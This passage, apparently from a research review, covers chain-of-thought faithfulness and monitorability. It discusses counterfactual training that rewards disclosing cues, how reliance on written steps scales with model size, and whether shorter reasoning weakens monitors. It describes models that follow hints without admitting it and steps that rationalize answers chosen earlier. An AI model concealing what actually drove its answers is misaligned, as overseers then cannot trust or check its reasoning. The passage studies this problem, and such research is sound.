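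The third experiment is the most useful for judging accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with no hints or loopholes. They then tested it on 1,000 other problems, with and without wrong hints. CoT Gradient was as accurate as ordinary training throughout when there were no hints, and both versions followed wrong hints about equally often.

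They differed in what they disclosed. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint it had followed. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgment stayed stable, and a looser measure of disclosure leveled off at about 90%. The explicit rate is better evidence, because the looser measure may count any appearance of the hinted number, as in the first experiment, and a model that has followed a hint will usually write that number as its conclusion.

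This comparison is stricter than most in earlier sections because the baseline is the same reinforcement learning without the restriction. The result also fits the design, which takes nothing away from the model when it answers. However, the comparison covers only one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers do not report repeated runs.

### Rewarding steps that reveal an influence

Hase and Potts, who also worked on the 40-task study, reward disclosure directly in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their method counts a chain of thought as faithful if a second model can use it to predict correctly how the first model would answer if the cue were removed from the question. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite the chain so that it states the cue's influence.

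Training then makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Chains get five times the weight if they changed whether the second model's prediction was right, compared with its prediction from the answer alone.

That weight could affect accuracy. A chain of thought usually helps the prediction when the cue changed the answer, so giving these cases more weight also rewards the model for being swayed by the cue. Hase and Potts found that a weight above five could make cues more influential, while a weight of five kept their influence roughly constant in large models.

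Disclosure increased substantially. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The G-mean, a score that combines detection and false alarms, is the square root of the monitorability formula above. It rose by 31 to 48 points on four tests with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model.

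Accuracy usually changed by at most 1 to 2 points. In a separate check, the researchers trained the same model on school science questions and tested it on 1,000 harder science and math questions. Accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%, a difference chance could easily explain, while the G-mean on the training task's cues rose from 61 to 84. The researchers suspect adding a reward for correct answers would remove the small losses elsewhere.

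A model can disclose what influenced its answer and still be wrong. One question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun had twice its mass, and a hidden note marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model chose that option without giving a reason. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and wrote that the note "seems wrong physically", but still chose the note's answer.

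The gains were narrow in other ways too:

- For cues that argued against an option, the G-mean rose only from 53 to 57 in Qwen3-235B, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues that favored one.
- When the second question was a more general variation on the first, predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of four tests this came from changes in the answers and not from clearer steps.
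- Skipping the rewriting and using reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two. It also worked less well on unfamiliar cues, with a score of about 67 against 81.

The last result suggests that reward alone teaches disclosure slowly if the model's outputs rarely mention an influence to begin with.

### A reward for reliance that did not increase it

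*Why2Speak*, from August 2026, reports a failed attempt to reward reliance. In its task, an assistant follows a conversation among several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning before each decision and received

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where both terms are 0 or 1. Dependence is 1 if the decision after the full chain differs from the decision after a shortened one. Only correct decisions earn the bonus, unlike in the formulas that Yu and colleagues used.

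The experimenters scored decisions with macro-F1, which gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. The untrained model scored 0.536, training for correctness alone gave 0.520, and two versions of the reliance bonus gave 0.549 and 0.500. The researchers consider these differences too small to distinguish from variation between training runs.

They measured reliance with a control that the reward lacked. Cutting the untrained model's chain in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the chain with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point gap estimates how much the content of the first half mattered. If the bonus had worked, this gap should have grown.

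| Training | Run 1 (points) | Run 2 (points) | Run 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correctness and reliance | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

*Reliance on the content of the chain after training. The untrained model scored 12.6.*

All six runs ended below the untrained model. The three runs with the bonus averaged 5.6 points higher than the three without it, but this difference is only about one standard error. Comparing only the second run of each would have shown an 18-point advantage for the bonus.

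The researchers suggest that a model could earn the bonus by relying on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content, because shortening a chain also disrupts its format. They did not test this explanation directly. Alternatively, the model may have learned very little, because all the responses got the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. A run with an estimated five to ten times as much usable signal produced no better decisions, but the researchers do not report whether it changed the model's reliance on its reasoning.

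The same objection applies in part to Yu and colleagues, whose causal-importance reward also truncated the chain without a filler control. But their reward raised sufficiency too, which requires another model to get the answer from the content of the text, so a model can't raise it just by depending on the presence of text. They also averaged over ten cuts instead of using a single yes-or-no comparison, which gives the model more to learn from.

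In the *Why2Speak* experiments with Qwen3-8B, a version trained to decide without writing any reasoning made the best decisions. It scored 0.620, about 0.07 above the best version trained to reason. Its score fell to 0.367 when the experimenters had it write a chain of thought.

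## 2025 to 2026: model size on tasks that need written steps

In the multiple-choice tests of 2023 and 2024, larger models appeared to rely less on their written steps, but they could answer many of those questions without writing any steps. In October 2026, Xin repeated the comparison on a task that needs written steps, meaning that a model does no better than chance if it must answer immediately.

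### Four boxes and a series of swaps

Each problem places the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and lists a series of swaps. After every swap, the model writes the contents of all four boxes. In the main test, the model receives a partial solution whose last state is wrong but possible, with the same four letters in a different order. The model then writes the remaining steps and the answer.

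| Step | Correct contents of boxes 1–4 | Contents if the model follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 3 | C B A D | A C B D (edited) |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 4 | C D A B | A D B C |
| 3. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | D C A B | D A B C |

*A three-swap example. The model sees the edited state after step 1 and writes steps 2 and 3 itself.*

A model that works from the written state ends with D A B C, while one that ignores it and works from the question ends with D C A B. These two results always differ, because applying the same swaps to two different arrangements can't make them the same. If the model ends with any other arrangement, it has made a mistake in tracking the swaps. Earlier tests with inserted mistakes were less certain, because an experimenter had to judge whether each mistake should have changed the answer.

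The test problems had 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, with 300 problems for each number of swaps. Xin ran them on 25 open models, counting a compressed copy of one of them. Qwen3, the largest family, had five sizes, each with a base version and one trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit (%) | Followed the edit (%) | Followed the edit, own steps correct (%) | Direct answer, 2 swaps (%) | Direct answer, 4 or more swaps (%) |
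|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 43.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 44.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
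| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

*Some of Xin's results, all for models with further training. A random guess is right 4.2% of the time.*

In both versions of Qwen3, the share of edits that the model followed rose from 16–18% at 0.6B to 97–100% at 14B. Without written steps, every model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps. At 4B and above, the further training made almost no difference to how much the models relied on the written steps.

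### How much of the rise is reliance

Over the 25 models, the share of edits followed and the accuracy of the model's own steps had a correlation of 0.99. Much of this comes from the scoring, because a model can follow an edit only by carrying out every remaining swap correctly. Suppose a model gets each swap right with probability p and always works from the last state on the page. If the edit comes at step m of k, then

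steps correct up to the edit = pᵐ

edit followed = pᵏ⁻ᵐ

If the edits are spread evenly along the chain, both average to the same number. The correlation would then be close to 1 even if every model relied completely on its steps.

Xin acknowledges this issue and repeats the count using only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Reliance on the steps still rose with model size among the 12 more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps than a larger model's does, even when the steps are right.

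This correction is incomplete, since a model that got the first steps right can still get later ones wrong. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B ended 77% of its edited runs in an arrangement that matched neither the edit nor the truth, and returned to the truth in 4%, about what guessing would give. It also solved 6% of the 24-swap problems with its own unedited steps. Small models may have relied on the written state as much as large ones did and carried it forward badly, or they may have tried to work from the question and failed. Comparing each model's results on edited runs with how often it finishes the remaining swaps correctly in unedited runs would help separate these two explanations.

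For the large models, the evidence is stronger than the paper suggests. A model could recover by silently redoing two swaps, rather than every swap from the start as Xin writes, because the correct state just before the edit is still in the text. Qwen3 14B can do two swaps without writing them down 58% of the time, yet it almost never returned to the true sequence. So on this task, reliance on the written steps does not fall as models grow to 14B, although it is unclear how much it rises.

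### A correlation with the opposite sign

Xin says the link between reliance and accuracy "confirms and sharpens" the 2024 finding of Bentham and colleagues, but the two studies found strong links in opposite directions. In the 2024 study, accuracy rose with the normalized same-answer rate, which is high when the steps make no difference. More accurate models relied less on their steps in that study and more in Xin's. The 2024 R² does not show the direction because it is a square. Xin explains the conflict with Lanham and colleagues by the kind of task, but does not mention that the 2024 correlation conflicts with Xin's result in the same way.

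The kind of task also explains this conflict. More accurate models needed their written steps less on most of the multiple-choice tests, but on problems with four or more swaps, a model can become more accurate only by writing better steps and using them.

The box problems allow a rough check. Qwen3 14B is right nearly every time when it writes its steps, so its same-answer rate must be close to its accuracy without them, which is about 58% with two swaps and 4% with four or more. For the 0.6B model, the rate should be low in both cases unless it favors certain arrangements. The same-answer rate would then probably rise with size on two-swap problems, as it did in 2023, but stay low at every size on longer ones. The difference in measures also contributes, because accuracy tends to raise both the same-answer rate, which counts as evidence against reliance on the steps, and the share of edits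 followed, which counts as evidence for it.

Xin's study covers one synthetic task and one kind of edit. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, and their reliance on written steps was already close to 100%, so the results cannot show where reliance might start to fall. A much larger model might do four or more swaps without writing them down, and Xin suggests tracking accuracy without steps for early signs of this. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain before answering. This matters because models often check their own work in such chains.

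### Mistakes that larger models repair

A study of math problems seems to show the reverse. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school problems, each with one wrong calculation, and had the models finish them. The error lowered accuracy by 58 points for Ministral 3B and 56 for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 7 for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Qwen3 235B. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the differences among the large models could be due to chance, but the gap between small and large models is far too big to be.

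In one problem, the given solution contained the error 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo, corrected it to 33 and got the right total, so it avoided the error without ignoring the text.

Xin argues that the two results are compatible because a wrong sum contradicts information still in the problem, so a capable model can recompute it. But the same is true of a wrong box state. The format may matter as much, since the math models could write anything, including a correction, while the box models had to continue a fixed list of states. A large model might have corrected the box states too if it had been able to comment on them.

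### Size and disclosure

Xin's result covers reliance but not disclosure. *Lie to Me* compared disclosure in 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both the total number of parameters and the number used per token.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy without hints (%) | Disclosure rate (%) |
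|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 32 | 73.3 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 87.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 86.9 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 84.6 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
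| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 7 | 67.7 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 79.0 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 71.8 | 39.7 |

*Disclosure in the 12 models of* Lie to Me.

The paper reports no clear relationship between model size and how often models disclosed the hint (R² of 0.07 for active parameters), and concludes that training and model family matter more. The two 32-billion-parameter models support this, since one disclosed the hint 56% of the time and the other 81%.

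But the lack of a trend depends on measuring size by active parameters. Among the 11 models of known size, those with more total parameters tended to disclose more (R² of about 0.55). Models that were more accurate without hints also tended to disclose more (R² of about 0.47 across all 12 models).

That may not be an effect of size, because the models come from nine families with different training. Comparing sizes within one family is a better test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compared Qwen3 models from 4 to 235 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were no more faithful before the paper's training, but gained more from it.

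The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 75% of the hints that influenced it in this study, compared with 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method of classifying the chains gave a rate of 68% and another gave 99%.

### What expert readers found

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models and label each one faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided explanations, so their labels don't measure reliance or disclosure. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued against judging faithfulness by reading.

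The paper concludes that higher accuracy does not reliably bring more faithful reasoning. Its example is the algebra test AQuA, where Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful chains (26% against 22%). This is weak evidence because the study averages about 74 chains per model and test, so a gap of 4 points is only about three chains.

The totals show a link in the other direction. The experts found unfaithful reasoning behind 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%), but also behind 185 of 790 correct ones (23%). Some of this gap may come from readers judging reasoning more harshly when its answer is wrong.

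On LogiQA, 18% of chains were labeled unfaithful for easy questions and 38% for hard ones. But Lanham and colleagues had found that models relied more on their steps when the sums were harder. Models may therefore rely on their steps most when they are least able to write good ones.

### Late steps often have little influence

In the box task, the answer isn't determined until the last swap, but ordinary chains often continue after the model's answer is settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model calculating which of five runners had the greatest average speed. The probability of its final answer was already 0.97 after the first step. Ten more steps, all with correct arithmetic, changed that probability by at most 0.03.

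Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the point at which steps stop mattering. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If M is the margin by which the model favors that answer over the strongest alternative, then

effect of the step = 100 × (M before − M after) ÷ |M before|

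Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and that later steps add little or even do harm. But the effect is lower after its peak by definition, and for two of the three models the peak on PrOntoQA came at the last step, so there were no later steps to compare. As they acknowledge, deleting the rest of the chain also leaves it unclear whether a late corruption has little effect because that step is unimportant or because the earlier steps are already enough. All three models were small (6.7 to 9 billion parameters).

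Tests of late steps can also go wrong if the chain ends by stating the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that corrupting the last third of grade-school math solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points. Removing the final answer line beforehand reduced the drop to 4 points, so the 76-point drop mostly reflects the model copying the answer.

Larger models were less likely to copy a wrong answer from the final line of the reasoning they were given. When Garcia gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line, those with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63–100% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%. A test that altered only the final line would make the larger models look less reliant on the written reasoning, even though the reasoning above that line supported the answer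 they gave.

The best evidence that influence fades comes from Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They used a truncation test to find the sentence in each chain that raised the model's confidence most. That sentence usually came well before the end, after 13–23% of the text for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. They left out questions that the model could answer correctly without steps and kept only chains that made it much more confident, so easy questions alone cannot explain the result.

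They then changed some of the numbers on either side of that sentence in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems.

| Numbers changed (%) | Same answer, changes up to the key sentence (%) | Same answer, changes after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 95 |
| 50 | 27 | 72 |

*Results of Scalena and colleagues. For changes up to the key sentence, they also removed everything after it.*

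The later text clearly mattered less, but changing half of its numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs. This may be partly because some of those numbers restated the answer, as in Garcia's experiment.

Scalena and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect, from the model's internal values, when the model had settled on an answer. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Much of the removed text is the model rechecking its work. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but that alone doesn't make it a rationalization, because it could have changed the answer if the model had found a mistake.

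## Whether requiring faithfulness must lower accuracy

Some of the methods described so far lowered accuracy and others raised it. But there is a simple argument that some loss is unavoidable, because restricting how a model can reach an answer cannot raise the highest accuracy it could achieve.

### The argument from restricted information

Suppose a model reads a question Q and writes steps C, and some rule then picks an answer. Let Y be the correct answer. The best possible rule picks whichever answer is most probable given what it can see, so the highest achievable accuracies are

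A(Q, C) = E[max_y P(Y = y | Q, C)]

A(C) = E[max_y P(Y = y | C)]

where E is the average over questions. A(C) can't exceed A(Q, C), because a rule that sees both the question and the steps can always ignore the question.

The two are equal when the steps contain all the information in the question that is relevant to the correct answer. Jia and colleagues define a similar property, completeness, but for the model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

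If the steps omit a needed fact in a share m of questions, and the model then guesses correctly in a share g of those cases, an otherwise perfect system loses

loss = m(1 − g)

If a fact is missing from 10% of two-option questions, the loss is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 points. The loss is 7.5 points with four options and nearly 10 with free-form answers. Factored decomposition lost about 4 points on yes-or-no questions, which by this formula would correspond to a missing fact in about 8% of them, if nothing else had gone wrong.

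There are two easy ways to avoid losing accuracy when the question is hidden. The reasoning steps can repeat the whole question, which defeats the purpose of hiding it. They can also state the answer, which preserves accuracy even if the model chose that answer before writing any steps, so the reasoning can still be a rationalization.

The argument also applies only to which influences a model relies on, not to whether it discloses them. A model can disclose an influence by adding a sentence, without changing its answer, which is consistent with Hase and Potts's finding that training for disclosure barely changed accuracy.

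### Why real systems can still gain

The inequality compares the best possible rules, and real models perform far worse than those rules. A well-posed question determines its answer, so the best possible rule that sees the question would always be right without any reasoning steps. Real models need steps because their computation is limited, and they still make mistakes when they use steps.

Let s be the number of points by which a real system falls short of the best rule with the same information. Then

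accuracy cost = [A(Q, C) − A(C)] − [s(Q, C) − s(C)]

The first bracket is never negative, but the second can be larger. In the two-option example, the best achievable accuracies are 100% and 95%. Suppose the system that sees the question scores 12 points below its best because misleading remarks distract it or it makes arithmetic errors, while the restricted system scores only 4 points below its best. They score 88% and 91%, so the restriction raises accuracy by 3 points.

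In earlier results, methods for making reasoning faithful also helped accuracy in two ways. Factored decomposition made a model less susceptible to users' wrong suggestions, and using a solver to do the calculations avoided Codex's arithmetic errors.

The inequality also assumes that both rules use the same steps. Training can change the steps, and a model that has to answer from them alone may learn to write better ones. The argument does not limit how large that gain can be.

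### Tasks on which the direct route is worth little

How much accuracy a model loses when it can't bypass its reasoning steps depends on how accurate it could be without them. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so one pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of operations in sequence. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any such fixed-depth computation can reach. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that if filler or a copy of the question replaces a model's steps, its accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, however the model was trained.

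On some tasks, a model that goes straight from the question to the answer can do no better than guessing. One such task is to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects and name the result, which has 60 possibilities. Small transformers that learned to write out each intermediate result solved this task at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps. On tasks like this one and Xin's box swaps, preventing a model from answering directly removes only lucky guesses, so it lowers accuracy very little.

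The theorem applies only to problems above a certain length, which depends on the model. Without intermediate steps, transformers with more layers could handle longer sequences before their accuracy collapsed. The theorem also doesn't show that hiding the question would preserve accuracy. Under the theorem, a model can still combine its steps with a fact it looks up in the question just before answering, and hiding the question would remove that fact.

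He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition math problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. A chain with shuffled sentences still contains the sentence that states the answer, so the model may mostly be copying it in the final pass. Accuracy on these problems depended on the steps, but the theorems do not require the steps to be faithful or even readable.

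### Putting missing facts into the steps

If reasoning steps lower accuracy by leaving out facts, one remedy is to add the missing facts. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) first looked for faulty chains that led to right answers, reading 50 chains by Llama 3.1 8B on each of six tests. Four tests had at most one such case each, while ProofWriter had 7 and PrOntoQA had 17. In one logic puzzle, the steps left out the fact that Gary is quiet and the rule that round, quiet things are not blue, but the model still gave the right answer.

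On ProofWriter, only 7 of 36 faulty chains led to a right answer, fewer than guessing would produce, so lucky guesses could explain those 7. Luck is a less likely explanation on PrOntoQA, where 17 of 23 faulty chains led to a right answer. An older model, Llama 2 13B, answered correctly after about 70% of its faulty chains on both tests.

To find the source of these answers, the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each statement in the question influenced the answer. When a faulty chain led to a correct answer, the statements it had omitted were unusually often among the most influential. A model would lose these correct answers if it no longer had access to the question.

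The QUIRE method has the model answer once, finds the three statements that most influenced that answer, and adds them to the prompt as hints. The model then writes new steps. QUIRE does this for three chains and takes a vote, giving more weight to chains that draw more on the question.

| Model and method | ProofWriter, accuracy (%) | ProofWriter, faithfulness score | PrOntoQA, accuracy (%) | PrOntoQA, faithfulness score |
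|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | 59.2 | 55.7 | 86.8 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vote over three chains | 60.6 | 57.8 | 93.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QUIRE without the hints | 60.2 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QUIRE | 63.0 | 58.0 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chain of thought | 65.0 | 52.9 | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, QUIRE | 65.0 | 56.3 | 92.5 | 69.5 |

*Results of Li and colleagues on 500 ProofWriter and 400 PrOntoQA questions.*

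Li and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers. The table supports the weaker claim that adding the facts did not lower accuracy. For Llama, the hints themselves raised accuracy on ProofWriter by 2.8 points, which is within chance for 500 questions, and did not raise it on PrOntoQA. Gemma was no more accurate on ProofWriter than it was with a plain chain of thought.

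The faithfulness score also depends on accuracy. For a right answer, it is the similarity of the steps to a reference proof, and for a wrong answer it is 1 minus that similarity. A model whose steps usually resemble the proof can therefore raise its score just by getting more answers right. On PrOntoQA, though, the hints made the steps more similar to the proofs while accuracy stayed at 95.0%. But resemblance to a proof doesn't show that the answer depended on the steps. QUIRE also picks its hints based on an answer the model has already given, so the new steps could be a better-documented rationalization of that answer.

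### Answering without the question

A more direct test is to hide the question and train the model to cope. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had Llama 3.1 8B write steps from a question and then predict the answer from the steps alone. The reward compares these steps with ones written by an untrained copy of the model:

reward = ln p(correct answer | steps) − ln p₀(correct answer | untrained model's steps)

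where p and p₀ are the probabilities according to the trained and untrained models. The baseline had the same training but could also see the question when it answered.

| Test | Steps only (%) | Steps and question (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Extra loss when the steps are damaged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.5 | 68.7 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| SVAMP | 42.3 | 43.3 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
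| Adding 15 numbers | 98.0 | 97.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 | 25.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 70.2 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

*Results of Viteri and colleagues. The last column is how much more accuracy the steps-only model lost than the baseline when the experimenters deleted or garbled parts of the steps.*

The average loss in accuracy is 3.6 points, but the results vary widely between tests. The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are well outside the paper's error margins, while the differences on the other three tests are within them.

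In the table, accuracy did not fall most on the tests where reliance on the steps rose most. ARC Challenge had by far the largest gain in reliance and no loss of accuracy, while MMLU had the largest loss of accuracy and only a small gain in reliance. We would expect a different pattern if greater reliance lowered accuracy.

How well models can answer directly from the question explains some of the differences. The untrained model got only 1% of the 15-number sums right, so hiding the question could hardly lower accuracy. Models can often answer MMLU's knowledge questions without reasoning first, and hiding those questions lowered accuracy a lot. But models can also answer most ARC Challenge questions this way, and hiding those did not lower accuracy.

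The training recipe also mattered. Viteri and colleagues tried several versions of the steps-only training, and the best version for each test reached 62.8% on MMLU and 62.2% on GSM8K, which would reduce the accuracy losses to 5.9 and 1.1 points. This comparison favors steps-only training because it uses the best of several results for that method and only one result for the alternative. Still, it suggests that a good part of the measured loss came from the optimization. The 5.9-point loss on MMLU is still more than chance would explain.

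Both models also had to keep their steps short, with limits of 50 to 150 tokens. This probably helps explain why even the baseline got only 63.3% on grade-school math. The untrained model's 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the large gains the paper reports over that model partly come from learning the format. The loss of accuracy could be quite different with higher token limits.

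*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gives some evidence on length from another task, predicting which questions a student will answer correctly. One model summarizes the student's past answers in text, and another makes predictions from the summary alone. Accuracy was usually within 2% of predicting directly from the past answers, and often higher. The gap shrank as the summaries got longer. Using the stronger model to write the summary worked 5–10% better than using it to read one, so the main difficulty was deciding what to include.

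Hiding the question makes the answer depend on the written reasoning, but the model can still choose an answer before it writes. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim full faithfulness. They argue that the steps contain ordinary reasoning and no private code, because other models, even the much weaker GPT-2, also predicted the answers better after reading the steps. However, their sample chains for math problems state the answer outright, so GPT-2 could have copied it.

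Liu and colleagues kept the question visible to the model and changed the fine-tuning, training models to make each step predictable from only the earlier steps that it logically needs. They measured unfaithfulness as the share of a model's dependence on earlier steps that falls on steps the current one doesn't logically need. On competition math, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 75.7% to 78.2% and its unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding the new objective barely changed either result, with accuracy at 78.5% and unfaithfulness at 19.7%. When they also deleted steps that led nowhere, unfaithfulness fell to 18.3%, still above its level before fine-tuning, and accuracy was 78.8%.

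### Whether the cost moves into computation

Steps that have to include everything relevant will tend to be longer and take more computation, so a method might keep its accuracy but require more time and money from users. Developers, however, have an incentive to train models to reason in fewer tokens. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, were among those who worried that this could remove the parts of the reasoning that people need for oversight.

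In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 competition math problems, using three methods to control response length. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. The group length penalty rewards correct responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses that are longer or shorter.

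| Training of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Average tokens on MATH-500 | MMLU accuracy (%) | Faithfulness score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92 | 4,406 | 89 | 29.8 |
| ThinkPrune | 91 | 1,781 | 86 | 29.6 |
| Group length penalty | 91 | 855 | 87 | 33.1 |
| L1, target of 3,000 tokens | 87 | 2,687 | 84 | 25.3 |
| L1, target of 1,000 tokens | 70 | 429 | 77 | 26.4 |
| L1, target of 512 tokens | 68 | 347 | 75 | 30.6 |

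*Results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. The MATH-500 figures for L1 come from 100 questions and the others from 500. The faithfulness score comes from separate tasks.*

With the group length penalty, the model wrote 81% less on MATH-500 and lost about 1 point of accuracy, which could be due to chance. On a corrected version of MMLU with more than 5,000 questions, it lost about 2 points, which is probably a real loss. So most of the original text was not needed for accuracy. Under the strictest limit, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 24 points, far more than chance could explain even with only 100 questions.

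Accuracy depends on how training shortens the reasoning as well as on how short the reasoning gets. Two trained versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, used nearly the same number of tokens on MATH-500 (1,467 and 1,422), but the one trained with the group length penalty got 90% right and the one trained with L1 got 67%.

Using a smaller model could also offset the extra computation of longer reasoning, since the computation for generating text grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With an L1 target of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B wrote 752 tokens and got 75% of MATH-500 right, while Qwen3-8B wrote 429 tokens and got 70%. The smaller model was therefore at least about as accurate with slightly less computation, but its faithfulness score was no better (24.3% against 26.4%).

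The faithfulness score here measures neither reliance nor disclosure directly. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, such as whether a patient with one different risk factor has diabetes. It predicts once without the chain of thought and once with it:

faithfulness score = (accuracy with chain − accuracy without chain) ÷ (1 − accuracy without chain)

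For the original Qwen3-8B, predictions improved from 68.3% to 77.8% correct, which is about 30% of the possible improvement.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions, usually more because the models had become less consistent than because of the loss of explanatory text. They gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, and that variation can't be predicted from any explanation. The change in the score correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

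In one diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for nearly everyone else, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its chains. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it still gave glucose as the deciding factor, but it answered yes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model no longer applied its stated rule consistently, which is in a sense a loss of accuracy as well as faithfulness.

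Shortening the chains reduced disclosure less. When a prompt contained a user's political views or other preferences, a monitor could still tell from the shortened chains whether the model had adapted its answer. The monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08. But on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that most colleagues favor a certain diagnosis, the score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models under the strictest L1 limit. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the chain ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%.

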